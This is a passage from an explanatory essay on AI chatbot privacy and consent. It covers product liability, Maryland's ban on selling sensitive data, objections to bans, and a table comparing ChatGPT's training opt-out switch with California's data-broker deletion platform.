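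Contracts can't exclude this liability, so terms that make users solely responsible for a chatbot's outputs won't defeat a claim under the directive. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe either. But a court may reduce a user's compensation if her own fault contributed to the damage, so clicking "approve" without reading could cost her part of the award. The preamble also excludes claims based only on an invasion of privacy, so the directive will constrain agents and harmful chatbot answers much more than training on chats.

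Privacy laws can also forbid a practice even when users consent to it. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or precise location. A company has no reason to offer discounts for consent or make refusal hard to find in its settings, because consent would not make the sale legal.

Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data does not cover transfers that a person directs a company to make, or a provider's use of health chats to train its own model. Another rule in the act might cover training. It allows companies to collect or process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. A chatbot can answer a question about medicines without training on it, so the argument that the rule forbids training looks strong, but no court appears to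 have ruled on it.

### Better choices or fewer of them?

The first objection to a ban, from people who would rather improve users' choices than replace them, is that it is paternalistic. Most participants in Farronato and colleagues' experiment accepted cookies even when the banner was neutral, and a ban would have overruled them. The objection is strongest when someone understands the risk and bears it alone. A programmer who runs an agent without checks on a spare computer that holds nothing valuable is making a sensible choice, and a law against that mode would only get in her way.

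The objection is weaker when hardly anyone makes the choice knowingly, as with the training switch, or when the choice affects other people. A woman's chats about her brother's illness are partly his business, whatever she has agreed to. A rule against training on health chats would still override people who want their conversations used to improve medical answers, unless it let them opt in.

Another objection is that products would get worse. Volunteers would supply fewer and less representative chats, so models might work worst for the people least likely to volunteer. Safety systems would also have fewer examples of misuse. But if 12% of users opted in, as in the earlier invented example, a service with 100 million users would still have 12 million volunteers. The provider could also pay for the kinds of conversations it lacked. Only the providers could find out whether that would be enough.

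The evidence on costs to small firms is stronger. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and cut the arrival of new ones by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused data, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. Audits have the same drawback, because they cost a firm with 20 employees proportionally far more than they cost Google.

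Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but those firms' users then have less protection. Maryland's act, for example, generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents. A ban can also be cheaper to follow than a consent requirement. A company that may not sell health data loses the income from selling it, but needs no banner, consent records or withdrawal system for those sales.

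The two sides could probably agree on a training switch that is off by default, but they disagree more sharply about what a user's "yes" should allow. If a "yes" fully authorises training, a provider has a strong reason to pursue it with the techniques that raised cookie acceptance. Under the weak licence that Solove proposes, the provider would gain less from a careless click and have less reason to seek one.

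### How two controls score

The table applies the six conditions to ChatGPT's training switch for personal accounts, as of December 2026, and to DROP, a control over data brokers rather than AI.

| Condition | ChatGPT's training switch | California's deletion platform |
|---|---|---|
| Protective default | No. Training is on until the user refuses. | No. Brokers may sell data until the person asks them to stop. |
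| Covers the practice people mind | Partly. It leaves out rated chats, some products with their own settings, and models already trained. | Partly. It leaves out exempt data, data the person gave the broker and companies that never registered. |
| Enforcement without goodwill | Partly. Regulators or users could sue over a broken promise if they discovered it. | Yes. The law sets a fine of $200 per request per day. |
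| Outside verification | No. | Not yet. Audits begin in 2028. |
| No penalty for refusing | Yes. The user keeps the same product and her chat history. | Yes. The person loses no service. |
| No silent reset or removal | Partly. OpenAI gives notice of new terms but can change the service without notice. | Yes. Brokers must keep deleting, and the legislature would have to change the law. |

Counting how many conditions a control meets would be misleading, because a serious failure on one can cancel success on the others. DROP does well on most of the conditions, but its 600,000 users are about 2% of California's adults. If half of California's adults would like brokers to delete their data, perfect compliance would protect about 4% of the people who want deletion. California could raise that figure much faster by requiring brokers to ask people before selling their data than by auditing brokers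 more often.

Setting ChatGPT's switch to "off" by default would help more people than any other single change, but more people would then rely on a setting that no outsider checks. A test on 300 accounts would be a cheap way to start checking it.
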